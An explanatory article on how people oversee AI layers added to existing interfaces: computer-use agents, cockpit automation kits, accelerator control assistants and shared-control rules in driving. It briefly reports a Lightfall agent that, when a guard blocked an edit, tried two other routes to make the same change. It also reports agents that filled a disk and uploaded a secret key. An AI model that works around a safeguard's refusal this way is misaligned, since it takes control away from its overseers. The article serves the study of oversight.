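# Operator oversight of AI layers placed above existing human-controlled interfaces

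## What an AI layer above an existing interface is

Many AI systems work through screens, buttons and command channels that people already used, rather than through controls of their own, and a person remains to watch. A simple example is an agent that books a holiday home through the ordinary website.

In *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2026) had 20 employees of a large technology company use a simulated agent. A researcher in another room controlled it with a mouse and keyboard, which let the team stage failures. Ten of the participants had to book accommodation on a rental site. They typed a request into a chat panel, then watched a mouse pointer move across the site, set the dates and price range, and press the search button. They could interrupt by pressing a button. At the end, the chat panel showed a message that the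 task was complete. In one of the six tasks, the run looked normal throughout, but the agent selected an option the participant had not asked for.

The website in this case is the *underlying interface*, meaning the screens, controls and command channels that existed before the AI and that the person can still use. The agent is the *AI layer*, an AI system that someone adds on top of such an interface to read it and then advise on it, operate it or alter the commands that people give through it. The participant is the *operator*, the person who is responsible for the task and supervises the layer while it works. Software that operates other software by reading the screen and using the mouse and keyboard is called a *computer-use agent*. The same three terms apply when a retrofit kit steers an ordinary car or a language model sends commands to a laboratory's control system. In each case the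 operator could in principle go back to the old controls.

### Three kinds of layer

Some layers only advise. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions, a tool in the control room of a high-voltage electricity grid. It presents evidence for and against a range of possible measures, and the engineer chooses between them. More usual tools give one recommendation to accept or reject.

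The booking agent belongs to a second kind, which operates the existing controls. It clicks and types in the user's place.

A third kind of layer alters the operator's own commands. The clearest examples come from research on driving, where this is called shared control. The driver and the automation act on the steering wheel at the same time, and the car follows the sum of their inputs. Under traded control, either the driver or the automation controls the car at any one time. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) sets out the debate over which of the two better avoids the known pitfalls of automation. On the rental site, a layer of this third kind might swap the day and month in a date the user types before the form receives it.

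The difference matters for supervision because bad advice has no effect until the operator acts on it, while a wrong click has usually happened by the time anyone sees it. An altered command may be even harder to notice, because the operator did give a command and has good reason to think the result is what they did.

### Supervisory control and being in command

An AI layer that operates the controls changes the person's job. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, stressed that automation changes what people do rather than simply removing some of it. Engineers call the new work *supervisory control*. The person sets goals for an automatic system, watches it and intervenes, instead of acting directly. The process may run by itself while the supervisor occasionally checks and adjusts it, as in a chemical plant, or the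 system may carry out one instruction, report back and wait for the next. The booking agent worked in the second way, with an interrupt button added.

An operator is *in command* if they can monitor the layer, understand it and override it in time to change the outcome. An operator can have any two of these abilities without the third.

- She lets the agent run in a background tab while she answers her mail. She knows the site well and could cancel the run at any moment, but the agent has entered June, and she is not looking. She cannot monitor.
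- She watches every click, and the interrupt button works. The agent ticks a rate called "saver", and she does not know that this rate excludes refunds. She sees the tick, could undo it, and has no reason to. She does not understand.
- She watches, notices the wrong month and presses the interrupt button as the pointer reaches "pay". The site has already taken the money. She cannot override, although the button was there all along.

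The staged error in the study by Cheng and colleagues falls somewhere between the first two cases. The wrong option was visible on the screen, but a participant had to compare it with the original request to catch it, and nothing else about the run gave them a reason to do so.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

The European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which raises the question of when oversight is effective. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), a group from psychology, law, philosophy and computer science, take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and hold that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if that person meets four conditions.

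The first is *causal power*, which means the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. How much power this takes depends on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that assesses university applications it may be enough that the overseer can disregard its output. An option that only seems to have an effect, such as a broken stop button or an intervention that the workplace ignores by default, is a "pseudo-option" and does not count. A button that halts a whole production line does count, even though using it is costly.

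*Epistemic access* means that the person knows enough about the decision situation to reach the goal, even if that knowledge is imperfect. They know what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to.

*Self-control* means that the person can choose any of the available actions and carry it out. Severe lack of sleep rules this out, as does a job so uneventful that a normal person cannot help drifting off. Sterz and colleagues' example of such a job is overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles.

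The last requirement is *fitting intentions*, which means that the person wants to reduce the risks and gives due weight to the interests of others. A racist who supervises an admissions system may have the power, knowledge and self-control, but use them to downgrade applicants of colour whom the system ranked highly.

Sterz and colleagues require causal power, epistemic access and self-control for moral responsibility as well as for effective oversight. On their account, effectiveness is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. Someone who has the title of overseer but lacks these three things is therefore not morally responsible for what the system does. People in that position seem to feel this. In the experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link to a drone crash, than participants who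 had one. This is evidence about how overseers see their role, but it doesn't show how many crashes either group could have prevented.

Causal power corresponds to the operator's ability to override, and epistemic access covers the abilities to monitor and understand. Self-control and fitting intentions add the operator's state and motives. Motives matter even when someone books a holiday house, because the user wants to finish the booking but also has to oversee the agent. Sterz and colleagues describe the same conflict in hiring, where a manager has to check an AI system for unfairness and also invite only the best candidates. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this double role is normal with AI agents, because the person who uses the agent for a goal must also interrupt it when something looks wrong. *Design Considerations for Human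 Oversight of AI* (2025) takes up the four conditions and suggests that motivating and satisfying work could make fitting intentions more likely, though this remedy suits a control room better than a private user at home.

Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much a given setting needs. They say empirical research is needed to establish which features of a system or a job support which condition, so their account is best read as a list of what to test.

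### Bainbridge's ironies

Automation can wear down the abilities its supervisor needs. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about process plants and flight decks, is the classic statement of this argument.

When a designer regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible, the operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and the operator may have little support for them. They consist of checking that the automatic system works correctly and taking over, or calling someone more experienced, when it does not.

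Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced process operator can bring a plant to a new level with a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. After a long period of monitoring, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one and find it hard to tell a fault in the plant from the effect of a clumsy correction. Knowledge of how the process behaves also fades, since people build it up by using it and recall it well only if they use it often. Bainbridge noted a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

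The operator also needs to know the present state of the process. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who has to take over immediately has minimal information to act on. A takeover usually means something has gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than average, but is instead out of practice and suddenly busy.

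Monitoring is also difficult for people. Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Alarms can take over the monitoring, but someone must then notice when the alarms fail. Plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge saw a more serious difficulty in checking a computer's decisions, which she called an "impossible task". If a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, the person cannot verify its decisions as they come and can only judge whether they look acceptable. If the plant brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why the same judgement should serve as the check.

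Her remedies included a short period of hands-on control in each shift, simulator practice, and computers that make decisions in a way and at a pace the operator can follow, even where this is technically less efficient. She also concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

This argument relies on other people's studies and does not apply equally to every layer. Bainbridge allowed that frequent alarms keep operators in practice, and that the system can shut down automatically where doing so is simple and cheap. A web form is near that case because it can be left half-completed for an hour while the user reads it, whereas an aircraft can't be paused in flight. This no longer holds once the payment button is pressed, and an agent may reach that button before the user has read the page. Mitchell and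 colleagues argue that Bainbridge's irony does apply to AI agents, including the loss of skill.

### Degrees of automation

How far Bainbridge's problems arise depends on how much of the task the layer takes over. Researchers have tried to put this on a scale since Sheridan and Verplank devised ten levels for the remote operation of undersea equipment. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces today's autonomy levels for AI agents back to that scheme. Its levels range from a human doing everything to the machine deciding and acting alone. In the version that *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture* applies to farm robots, a robot at level 4 proposes an action and the human can choose another. At level 6, the robot carries out its own decision unless the human vetoes it within a limited time.

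Parasuraman and colleagues added a second dimension, the stage of the work: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The *degree of automation* combines the two, as *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* explains. It rises when automation reaches a later stage and when it does more within a stage. The booking task looks like this at four degrees:

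| Degree | What the layer does | What the user still does |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Collects the houses that are free in the first week of May | Compares them, chooses one, fills in the form |
| Second | Also works out the full price of each and marks those without refunds | Chooses one, fills in the form |
| Third | Also recommends one house | Accepts it or picks another, fills in the form |
| Highest | Also fills in the form and pays | Watches, and stops the agent if something is wrong |

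The level can still vary within the last row. An agent that waits for the user's approval before paying has a lower degree of automation than one that pays after ten seconds unless the user objects. The scale gives only a rough order, so it cannot rank a layer that does all of the analysis alone against one that does only part of the choosing. It has still proved useful in experiments, which link higher degrees of automation to better routine work and poorer recovery after a failure.

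Newer scales for AI agents name the role of the user instead. One by Feng and colleagues, which *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* adopts, has five levels. At the first the user is an "operator", who directs every action. Then come "collaborator", "consultant" and "approver", whom the agent consults only when a specified risk comes up. The fifth role, at the far end of the scale as Cheng and colleagues summarise it, is "observer". ("Operator" is narrower there than in the sense used above, which covers the responsible person at every degree.)

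A role such as approver gives a person authority. Air traffic controllers also have it, since human operators bear the ultimate responsibility for the safety of air traffic, as Leyli-abadi and colleagues note. But authority is useful only if there is time to exercise it. Sterz and colleagues observe that an overseer who can override an output only for a split second may have no causal power. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, came to a similar view from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. They list four components of oversight: knowledge of the system, observation of its actions, control over its behaviour and timely intervention. They argue that intervention is meaningful only if the user has enough of the other three to act while a divergence is still small. The question for the evidence from cockpits, control rooms, cars and computer screens is therefore whether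 a person who formally holds authority over a layer can use it in time.

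## Where the layer connects and what the operator's own controls still do

An operator can step in only if her own controls still work while the layer is running and she can see what the layer has done. Both depend on where the layer connects. Some layers press the buttons a person would press, and others send commands through a channel that bypasses them.

### A click under the user's login

A computer-use agent repeatedly observes the current state of the software, chooses an action and carries it out. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, call these stages perception, decision and execution. Some agents perceive only a screenshot, so the model has to work out from the pixels where each button is. Others also read the structure of the web page or the labels that software provides for screen readers, which identify each button exactly.

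The agent presses "search" on a rental site by sending a mouse click at a pair of screen coordinates. The browser passes this on like any other click, and the site treats it as an action by the logged-in user. The agent can therefore read and change anything the user's account can, unless someone has set up an account with fewer permissions for it.

The screen may change between the screenshot and the click. Chen and colleagues point out that windows move and permission prompts appear after the agent has formed its plan, so even a short delay can make a correct decision wrong. A small error in the coordinates can also make the click land on the neighbouring button.

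Many agents also bypass the screen. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, is a set of 108 long computer tasks in which agents can click, write code or edit files directly. The model GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and application programming interfaces (APIs, the functions that one program offers to another). Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 37% on the screen and 37% on code. A user who follows the mouse pointer would miss most of what GPT-5.5 does, because a script can rewrite a spreadsheet file without moving the pointer. Chen and colleagues note that a command or API call is often easier to log than a click, but a single one can affect far more.

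The user's mouse and keyboard normally keep working while the agent fills in the form. She can take over at any field, but she can also type into one that the agent is about to fill.

### A robotic arm in the copilot's place

Upgrading a military aircraft's electronics can cost tens of millions of dollars, according to DARPA's *Increasing automation in existing aircraft*. DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency, therefore started the Aircrew Labor In-Cockpit Automation System (ALIAS), a programme to develop a removable kit that could fly an existing aircraft from takeoff to landing with fewer people on board. Two companies built competing versions of the kit.

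Smithsonian Magazine's *Siri, Land the Plane* describes a Boeing 737 simulator demonstration in which Aurora Flight Sciences put a robotic arm where the copilot would sit. The arm turned dials and flipped switches on the autopilot and automatic landing system, and a camera on the arm verified the settings. The arm also moved the throttles and, after touchdown, engaged reverse thrust one engine at a time. The pilot gives orders, such as a new altitude or heading, on a tablet or by voice, and the tablet also produces checklists. Aurora's programme manager, Jessica Duda, said the kit looks a little different in every aircraft. Some installations grip the yoke, and some rely more on cameras.

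In this version, the pilot keeps her own seat and controls, and she can see the layer act because dials and levers move in front of her.

Sikorsky's version fits under the cabin floor. According to DARPA's *ALIAS Pushes the Envelope on Aircraft Automation* (2016), it connects to the aircraft's mechanical, electrical and diagnostic systems, and the pilot flies by swiping and tapping on a tablet. In cars, openpilot also sends its commands through the vehicle's own electronics. A kit like this can receive data without photographing a gauge, but it has no robotic arm whose movements the pilot can watch.

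DARPA reported that installing and removing the kits did not affect airworthiness. That is good evidence that the aircraft can fly without the layer, but it doesn't show whether its pilots would stay in practice. In February 2022, a Black Hawk helicopter with Sikorsky's system flew with nobody aboard, so no one could use the old controls in the cockpit.

### From a typed request to a moving magnet

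The Advanced Light Source in Berkeley is a ring-shaped particle accelerator that supplies X-rays to more than 40 experimental stations. Its control system, EPICS, has over 230,000 channels, each holding a value that a program can read or, in some cases, set. Operators normally work with these channels through panels made with the Phoebus toolkit. Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues added a language-model layer called the Accelerator Assistant, described in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (2026).

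In their main example, an operator asks about the insertion devices, which are magnets with an adjustable gap that shape the X-ray beam. He wants the range of gaps over the last three days, and then a scan that moves each device through that range and back while measuring the beam's vertical size. The request reaches the magnets in these steps:

1. A language model rewrites the request as a short task description, and the system selects the tools it needs.
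2. The system writes a complete plan, with the inputs and outputs of each step, before any tool runs.
3. A search tool turns phrases such as "ID gap" into exact channel names, using a database of about 10,000 important channels.
4. The system fetches the archived values, and a first script finds the smallest and largest gap of each device.
5. A model writes a second script for the scan, with 30 positions, a five-second wait at each and five measurements.
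6. Once the operator approves, the script runs in an isolated environment and sends new gap values through EPICS. The magnets move.
7. A third script plots the result.

The measurement took about an hour. Hellert and colleagues say that preparing it took a few minutes and would have taken an expert several hours. This comparison is an estimate for one task and was not timed.

The layer produces a full plan before it acts because it is built on *Osprey*, a framework that Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc (2025) designed for facilities where mistakes are expensive. The operator can read, edit or reject the steps in advance, whereas an agent that decides step by step gives her few natural points to check its work before something irreversible happens. Osprey also separates a read-only mode, for analysis and plotting, from a mode that can write to the machine, and the Advanced Light Source requires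 approval for every write.

The operator can read the plan, the scripts and the resulting plots. The Phoebus panels remain the standard interface, and the assistant can generate a new Phoebus display of selected channels, so the operator can supervise by watching the machine itself on a screen she already knows. She may need this most at step 3, because if the search tool picks the wrong channel, even a correct script will move the wrong magnet.

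### Lightfall and its shared functions

In *Lightfall*, Pandolfi, Guenzing and colleagues (2026) describe a control platform they have been testing at one of the same facility's beamlines, the stations where scientists use the accelerator's X-rays. Every panel, device and scan procedure has an API, which both the on-screen buttons and a language-model agent inside the application call. The agent can use a new panel as soon as someone installs it. Lightfall is a borderline case of an added layer because its developers designed the graphical interface and the agent together, but a scientist can still do the work without the agent.

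In one session, a scientist typed a request for an automatic scan moving two detector axes between 0 and 5. The agent set up a separate program that chooses each next measurement, started the scan and returned a summary of the settings. The measurements then appeared on a live plot. The agent's read and write access depends on the login of the person using it. For example, it can set devices and abort scans under a staff login but not under an ordinary user's login. The scientist sees the agent's reasoning in a chat pane, next to the device panels and the buttons to pause, stop or abort a scan.

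Lightfall's agent can also rewrite the panels. A scientist asked for a new panel to transfer samples between two chambers, and the agent matched the names he used to registered devices. It marked one match as doubtful but assigned "LL Z" to the wrong device without marking it, and the scientist had to find the error himself. The automatic checks on a new panel cover whether the code is valid and loads, so a control that works but moves a different motor from the one on its label can pass them.

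If the scientist had missed the mistake, they could have stopped the agent and fallen back on using the panel by hand, but they would have been operating the wrong device. Lightfall saves each change to a panel in a version history, so staff can restore an earlier version, but only if they know that something is wrong. The evidence on this part is informal. Pandolfi and colleagues collected about 10 to 20 requests while a developer was present and could intervene.

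### What goes missing at a screen made for people

Designers of screens and cockpits could assume that the same person read and pressed the buttons, at human speed. When an AI layer is placed between the operator and the controls, the operator loses some of the information they used to get from doing the work.

The operator most clearly loses time to check each action. Someone who fills in a form usually has to look at each field. In *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.8 could send several actions in one batch, and it averaged 482 actions over 103 steps, or nearly five for each new look at the screen. OpenAI simulated GPT-6 Astra's speed on this benchmark and estimated roughly 40 minutes per task, while a skilled person takes a median of about 1.6 hours. An operator who wanted to follow every action live would have to read at more than twice the pace of someone doing the job. Aurora's arm, by contrast,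 was so slow that people who saw the video questioned its value. Duda answered that the team was being careful on a first attempt and that the arm could move much faster. The extra speed would make the arm more useful but also harder for an operator to follow.

Operators also get information through their hands. A driver who shares the steering wheel with the automation feels it pull, and a pilot feels the resistance of a yoke. If the aircraft's yokes are mechanically linked, she also feels a robotic arm move the yoke beside her. When she taps a tablet instead, she learns almost nothing about the aircraft by touch. The loss is small on a web form, because a mouse click gives little feedback by touch.

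Warnings, however, work only if someone reads and heeds them. *OSWorld 2.0* describes an agent that noticed the computer had about 398 MB of disk space left, then downloaded 372 MB of audio files and filled the disk. A person at the keyboard might have stopped to free some space, but an operator who only glances at the screen now and then may never see the figure. Another agent uploaded a software project that had a secret access key in one of its files.

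The agent may also treat things a person would ignore as instructions. Chen and colleagues note that what an agent sees can mix the user's wishes with ordinary page content and an attacker's deceptive text.

### Checks below the layer

Lightfall's developers rely on device controllers and separate hardware for safety, and do not count the agent or its tools as part of the safety system. The controllers enforce motion limits and check commands, while the hardware guards against radiation and controls access to enclosures. Both reject unsafe commands, whether they come from the agent, a scientist or another program.

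If the agent misplaces a decimal point and orders a motor with a limit of 10 to position 50 instead of 5, the controller compares 50 with the limit and refuses the command. The check does not depend on why the agent chose 50 or whether the scientist approved it, so it still works when the layer misinterprets a request or the operator is inattentive.

A check below the layer also covers every route to the device, whereas checks inside the layer have to cover each route separately. In one Lightfall session, a guard blocked the agent from using the editor to rename a label. The agent then tried to make the change with the tool that creates panels, and then by running code directly. Guards blocked these attempts too, and the agent stopped and asked the user what to do. If either of those other routes had been unguarded, the agent would have made the change despite the first refusal.

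Osprey lets a facility set permitted ranges and list the channels that the Accelerator Assistant may or may not write to. These rules apply to commands that pass through Osprey. The control system underneath Osprey applies the same safety constraints to the assistant as to human operators.

But a low-level check blocks only forbidden actions, and most mistakes are permitted actions. A motor controller will move the wrong motor if the command is within its limits. A rental site can reject a departure date that comes before the arrival date, but it can't detect that the user wanted May rather than June. Uploading a file is also an ordinary action, even when the file contains a secret key.

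### Telling the layer's actions from the person's

If something goes wrong, the operator may need to know whether she or the layer did it. The underlying interface often doesn't record this. A booking site, for example, normally records that a customer's account made a reservation, but not whether the customer or the layer made it. To find out, the operator needs a record made by the layer itself or by the software that runs it.

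The same difficulty arises in a cockpit. A recorder that stores only the throttle's position would show the same movement whether a pilot's hand or a robotic arm made it, so ALIAS would need its own log to tell the two apart. DARPA and Smithsonian Magazine do not describe how ALIAS labels its actions in flight records.

The Accelerator Assistant ties each session to an individual user, and every run leaves logs, data files and a notebook containing the code. An archive of magnet gaps shows when a gap changed, and the notebook can show that the assistant's script changed it. If there is no notebook for that time, a person probably made the change from a panel. That inference is weaker than direct evidence from a notebook because it assumes that no run is missing from the logs.

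Lightfall comes closest to a full answer. Its logbook records every function the agent calls, the settings used and the identity of the person whose login triggered the call. The record therefore shows both that the agent acted and on whose authority. The logbook records the same details for an outside agent, such as a coding assistant on a scientist's laptop, which works with the user's permissions once the user has approved the connection. Pandolfi and colleagues say that a session can be fully reconstructed from the record alone, but they report no test in which someone who was not present tried to reconstruct one.

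### How much error is left for the operator

*OSWorld 2.0* gives a rough indication of how often a computer-use agent completes a long task correctly. In one task, the agent has to submit an expense claim by reading the company's guidelines, collecting receipts from email and charges from a bank account, and filling in an old web portal. A new email may arrive halfway through and change what the claim should contain.

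The benchmark divides each task into about 27 checkpoints on average and reports two figures. *RSIAgent* (2026) expresses both in terms of a score between 0 and 1 for each task. The *partial score* is the average of these scores, as a percentage. *Full completion* is the percentage of tasks that score 1, which means the agent passed every checkpoint. An agent that does one task perfectly and earns 60% on another has a partial score of 80% but a full completion rate of 50%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, charts full completion.

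The best full completion rate on *OSWorld 2.0* was 20.6% in June 2026. It had roughly doubled by November, according to the leaderboard of Snorkel AI, a partner in the benchmark. The website Steel.dev, which collects published results, adds figures from model developers.

| Model | Source and conditions | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Benchmark's developers, June 2026 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
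| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, lower entry | Snorkel AI | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, higher entry | Snorkel AI | 44.3% | 77.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, offline tasks only | Not listed | 72.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google, offline tasks only, best of three runs | Not listed | 69.2% |

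These rows do not form a ranking, because the benchmark changed in August and the offline version has only 82 of the 108 tasks. Snorkel AI lists Claude Opus 5 twice at the same settings without explaining the difference. Neither entry's full completion rate matches a whole number of tasks out of 108, so the entries may leave out some tasks or average several runs.

Even on the higher entry, Claude Opus 5 left something wrong or missing in more than half of the tasks. It fully completed 44.3% of them and had a partial score of 77.7%, so the tasks that fell short must have earned about 60% of their credit on average. The corresponding average for Claude Opus 4.8 in June was 43%. As agents improve, then, an operator receives fewer failed jobs, but those jobs are closer to finished and may well be harder to recognise as failures.

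AI systems score much higher on short tasks. OSWorld-Verified is built on the older version of the benchmark, whose tasks take people a median of about two minutes. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the best system at 90.2%. Task length also made a large difference within *OSWorld 2.0*. In June, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 20–24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and no model in that comparison completed any that take longer than 163 minutes.

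The agents in the June tests could generally click and write code. They failed because they forgot a condition in the request, missed a message that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, or did not check the result. They spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from errors and repairing them.

A separate check can catch some of these errors. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) splits the work among a manager that plans, an executor that acts and an auditor that can inspect the result but not change it. The auditor checks whether a step is done instead of relying on the executor's report. On a subset of 34 tasks, this setup raised full completion for Claude Opus 4.7 from 20.0% to 34.3%. The gain cannot be attributed to the auditor alone, because the executor also started each step with a fresh memory. About two thirds of the tasks still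 contained an error at the end.

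## Whose command takes effect when operator and layer disagree

When an operator spots a mistake, she usually gives her own command while the layer is still giving a different one. The designer of the connection between them has already decided what happens next, usually by choosing one of three rules. *Switching*, called traded control in the driving studies, gives control to one party at a time. *Blending* carries out a weighted average of the two commands. *Filtering* carries out the operator's command if it is in a permitted set, and otherwise carries out the closest permitted command.

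The examples below use steering commands, where positive means right and negative means left. u_h is the operator's command, u_a is the layer's, and u is the command the machine carries out.

### Switching

With switching, u equals either u_h or u_a. When the operator has control, her command therefore takes full effect, however large the layer's command is. Her difficulty is getting control in time and keeping it, which depends on what triggers the switch.

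George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, tested one version in a driving simulator. When the driver applied a torque (turning force) of more than 0.2 newton metres to the wheel, which is a light touch, the automation's influence dropped to zero. Once the torque had stayed below that threshold for a second, the automation gradually took over again. A driver who swerved round an obstacle and then relaxed her grip would hand back control without having decided to.

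The automation can also trigger the switch of control. In *Who's the boss?*, Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues (2020) compared five ways of driving a simulated vehicle and examined how well each covered for driver and automation faults. In one, the driver took over from an autopilot by pressing a button. In another, called Active Safety, the automation took over when it predicted a collision with an obstacle. They found that driver and automation together coped poorly with the driver's faults when the automation intervened in manual driving, even though it is meant to intervene to catch such faults.

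Desktop software often has no explicit rule. If a user and an agent share a mouse and keyboard without a lock, the later input stands. If the user corrects a field from June to May, the agent may change it back a few seconds later because its plan still includes entering June. The user can take control only by pressing the interrupt button.

### Blending

Blending computes

u = (1 − α) · u_h + α · u_a

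where α is the layer's share of control, between 0 and 1. At α = 0 the operator has full control, and at α = 1 the layer does. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) describes this kind of weighted sum as the de facto standard in shared control and notes its wide use in assistive wheelchairs, where the person's command comes from a joystick.

A large enough share for the layer leaves the operator unable to prevail. Suppose that α is 0.7, the layer steers left with a command of −10, and the operator's joystick goes no further than +20. She pushes it all the way to the right:

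u = 0.3 · 20 + 0.7 · (−10) = 6 − 7 = −1

The wheelchair still turns left, even though she has noticed the error, understood it and reacted as strongly as the joystick allows. In general, if H is the largest command she can give and A is the size of the layer's opposing command, she can reverse the direction only if α is smaller than H/(H + A). Here the limit is 20/30, or about 0.67.

Designers usually let α, the robot's share of control, vary. In *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025), α rises with the robot's confidence about what the user is trying to do, up to a maximum of 0.8, so that the user always keeps some control. That may be too little. At α = 0.8, a user's full push to +20 contributes only 4, and any opposing robot command beyond −5 outweighs it. The user can still correct the robot if resisting lowers its confidence, and therefore α, but may be unable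 to if the robot remains confident in a wrong guess.

*Autonomy Infused Teleoperation with Application to BCI Manipulation* (2015) offers a remedy for people who control a robot through a brain–computer interface. It guarantees each user a minimum share of control, set according to their needs and abilities. If the user's command and the robot's differ widely, the user's share also rises above a safety threshold so that they can break away from the robot's command. In the joystick example, raising the operator's share from 0.3 to 0.5 would change the result from −1 to +5. However, the robot also loses influence when the gap comes from the user's mistake or a noisy signal.

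Averaging the operator's and the layer's commands can produce a result worse than either. If the operator steers left round a post with −10 and the layer steers right round it with +10, an equal blend gives 0 and drives into the post. Many commands also have no useful average. A booking agent can't sensibly enter a date halfway between the user's choice of May and its own choice of June, so layers on ordinary software have to switch between commands or filter them.

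### Sharing control through touch

When software blends a driver's commands with the automation's, she may notice only that the car responds oddly. In *haptic shared control*, she and the automation both act on the same steering wheel, so she can feel why the car responds as it does. Griffiths and Gillespie, in *Shared Control Between Human and Machine*, described a motorised steering control that lets the driver feel, through its push, where the automation is steering, so that she can go along with it or override it.

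Because the two torques add together, a driver who can apply 10 newton metres can overcome a motor limited to 3 with 7 to spare. A cap on the motor's torque therefore protects her as a low α does in a computed blend, and she can feel how much of her strength she is using. In an Airbus with sidesticks, the computers add the two pilots' inputs together, but neither stick moves with the other. The pilots therefore can't feel each other's inputs, and a light and a spoken warning alert them when both are moving their sticks.

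Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011), in *Haptic shared control*, note that design guidelines commonly call for people to interact continuously with the automation and keep final authority. They found good evidence that sharing control by touch helps in the short term, but little evidence about its long-term effects. In an experiment from that time by Mulder and Abbink, obstacles appeared with 1.4 seconds left before contact. Drivers hit the obstacle 21.2% of the time when steering alone and 15.2% with haptic shared control, according to *Buzz Buzz* (2026).

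George and colleagues directly compared the rules when the automation was at fault. Their 24 drivers, aged 23 to 36 and mostly from a university, wore a virtual reality headset and held a motorised steering wheel. The car drove at a fixed 50 km/h along a two-lane road with slower traffic to overtake. Each driver completed four runs with haptic shared control and four with the switching rule described above. In all eight of these runs, the automation steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had not detected him.

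Drivers reacted much sooner when they shared the wheel, by 1.33 standard deviations. They also stayed further from a collision, with 0.35 standard deviations more time remaining before impact, and their strongest corrections took 0.57 standard deviations less force. These results favour haptic sharing, but part of the gap in reaction times may come from how the team measured them. Under sharing, the team timed a reaction from the moment the driver's torque opposed the automation's, and under switching, from the moment the driver gained authority. The switching rule also had none of the warning sounds that a production car might have. The drivers knew that the automation was unreliable and met a failure on every run, so their situation was very different from that of a driver who meets one after a year of good service.

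The drivers' sense of control was a poor guide to their performance. Slower reactions correlated with higher ratings of control, the opposite of what George and colleagues expected. They suggest that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which may feel more like control than a small early one.

### Filtering

A filter changes the operator's command u_h as little as possible, choosing the permitted command u that minimizes |u − u_h|. If the permitted range is −5 to +5, a command of +3 passes unchanged and a command of +8 becomes +5.

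The operator's commands take effect only within that range. A larger command makes no difference, since +20 is also reduced to +5. Suppose a filter treats the centre line of a road as a wall, and a child runs out from the right. The driver sees that the opposite lane is empty and tries to swerve into it, but the filter keeps the car from crossing the line. Whoever defined the permitted set made that decision for her, perhaps years earlier. A filter can also act when the driver does nothing. If the car approaches a sharp bend at full speed, not braking lies outside the permitted set, so the filter brakes.

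Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, built such a filter for a racing simulator. It uses two quantities. V is the smallest margin, to the edge of the track or to another car, that would occur if the car took the safest possible actions from now on. Q is the same margin if the driver's command comes first and the safest actions follow. The filter permits a command only if

Q ≥ γ · V

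where γ is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. If V is 4 metres and γ is 0.9, the command must leave a margin of at least 3.6 metres. The driver can get closer to the edge, but only gradually, and the filter starts to nudge her well before the last moment.

The team compared this with a "last-resort" filter, which leaves the driver's command unchanged until V reaches zero and then replaces it entirely with the safest one available. This filter therefore works as a switch that the automation controls. Each of 83 participants drove for ten minutes with one of the two filters or with no help.

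The gradual filter intervened during 30.3% of the driving time, against 19.7% for the last-resort filter, but its changes were smaller, averaging 0.184 against 0.305 on a measure that combines steering, throttle and brake. Drivers using it left the track significantly less often than drivers without help. The two filters did not differ significantly in safety, but drivers with the gradual filter reported significantly more control than those with the last-resort filter, and not significantly less than those who drove alone.

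Oh and colleagues count this as preserving the driver's agency, but the result can also be read as worrying. The layer altered people's commands for nearly a third of the time, with arrows on the screen to show each change, yet they felt about as much in control as people whose commands were unaltered. If the permitted set had been wrong, they would not have known it from how much in control they felt. The set could have been wrong, because a neural network estimated V and Q from practice in the simulator, and the theoretical guarantee holds only if that estimate is valid.

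### Airbus and Boeing

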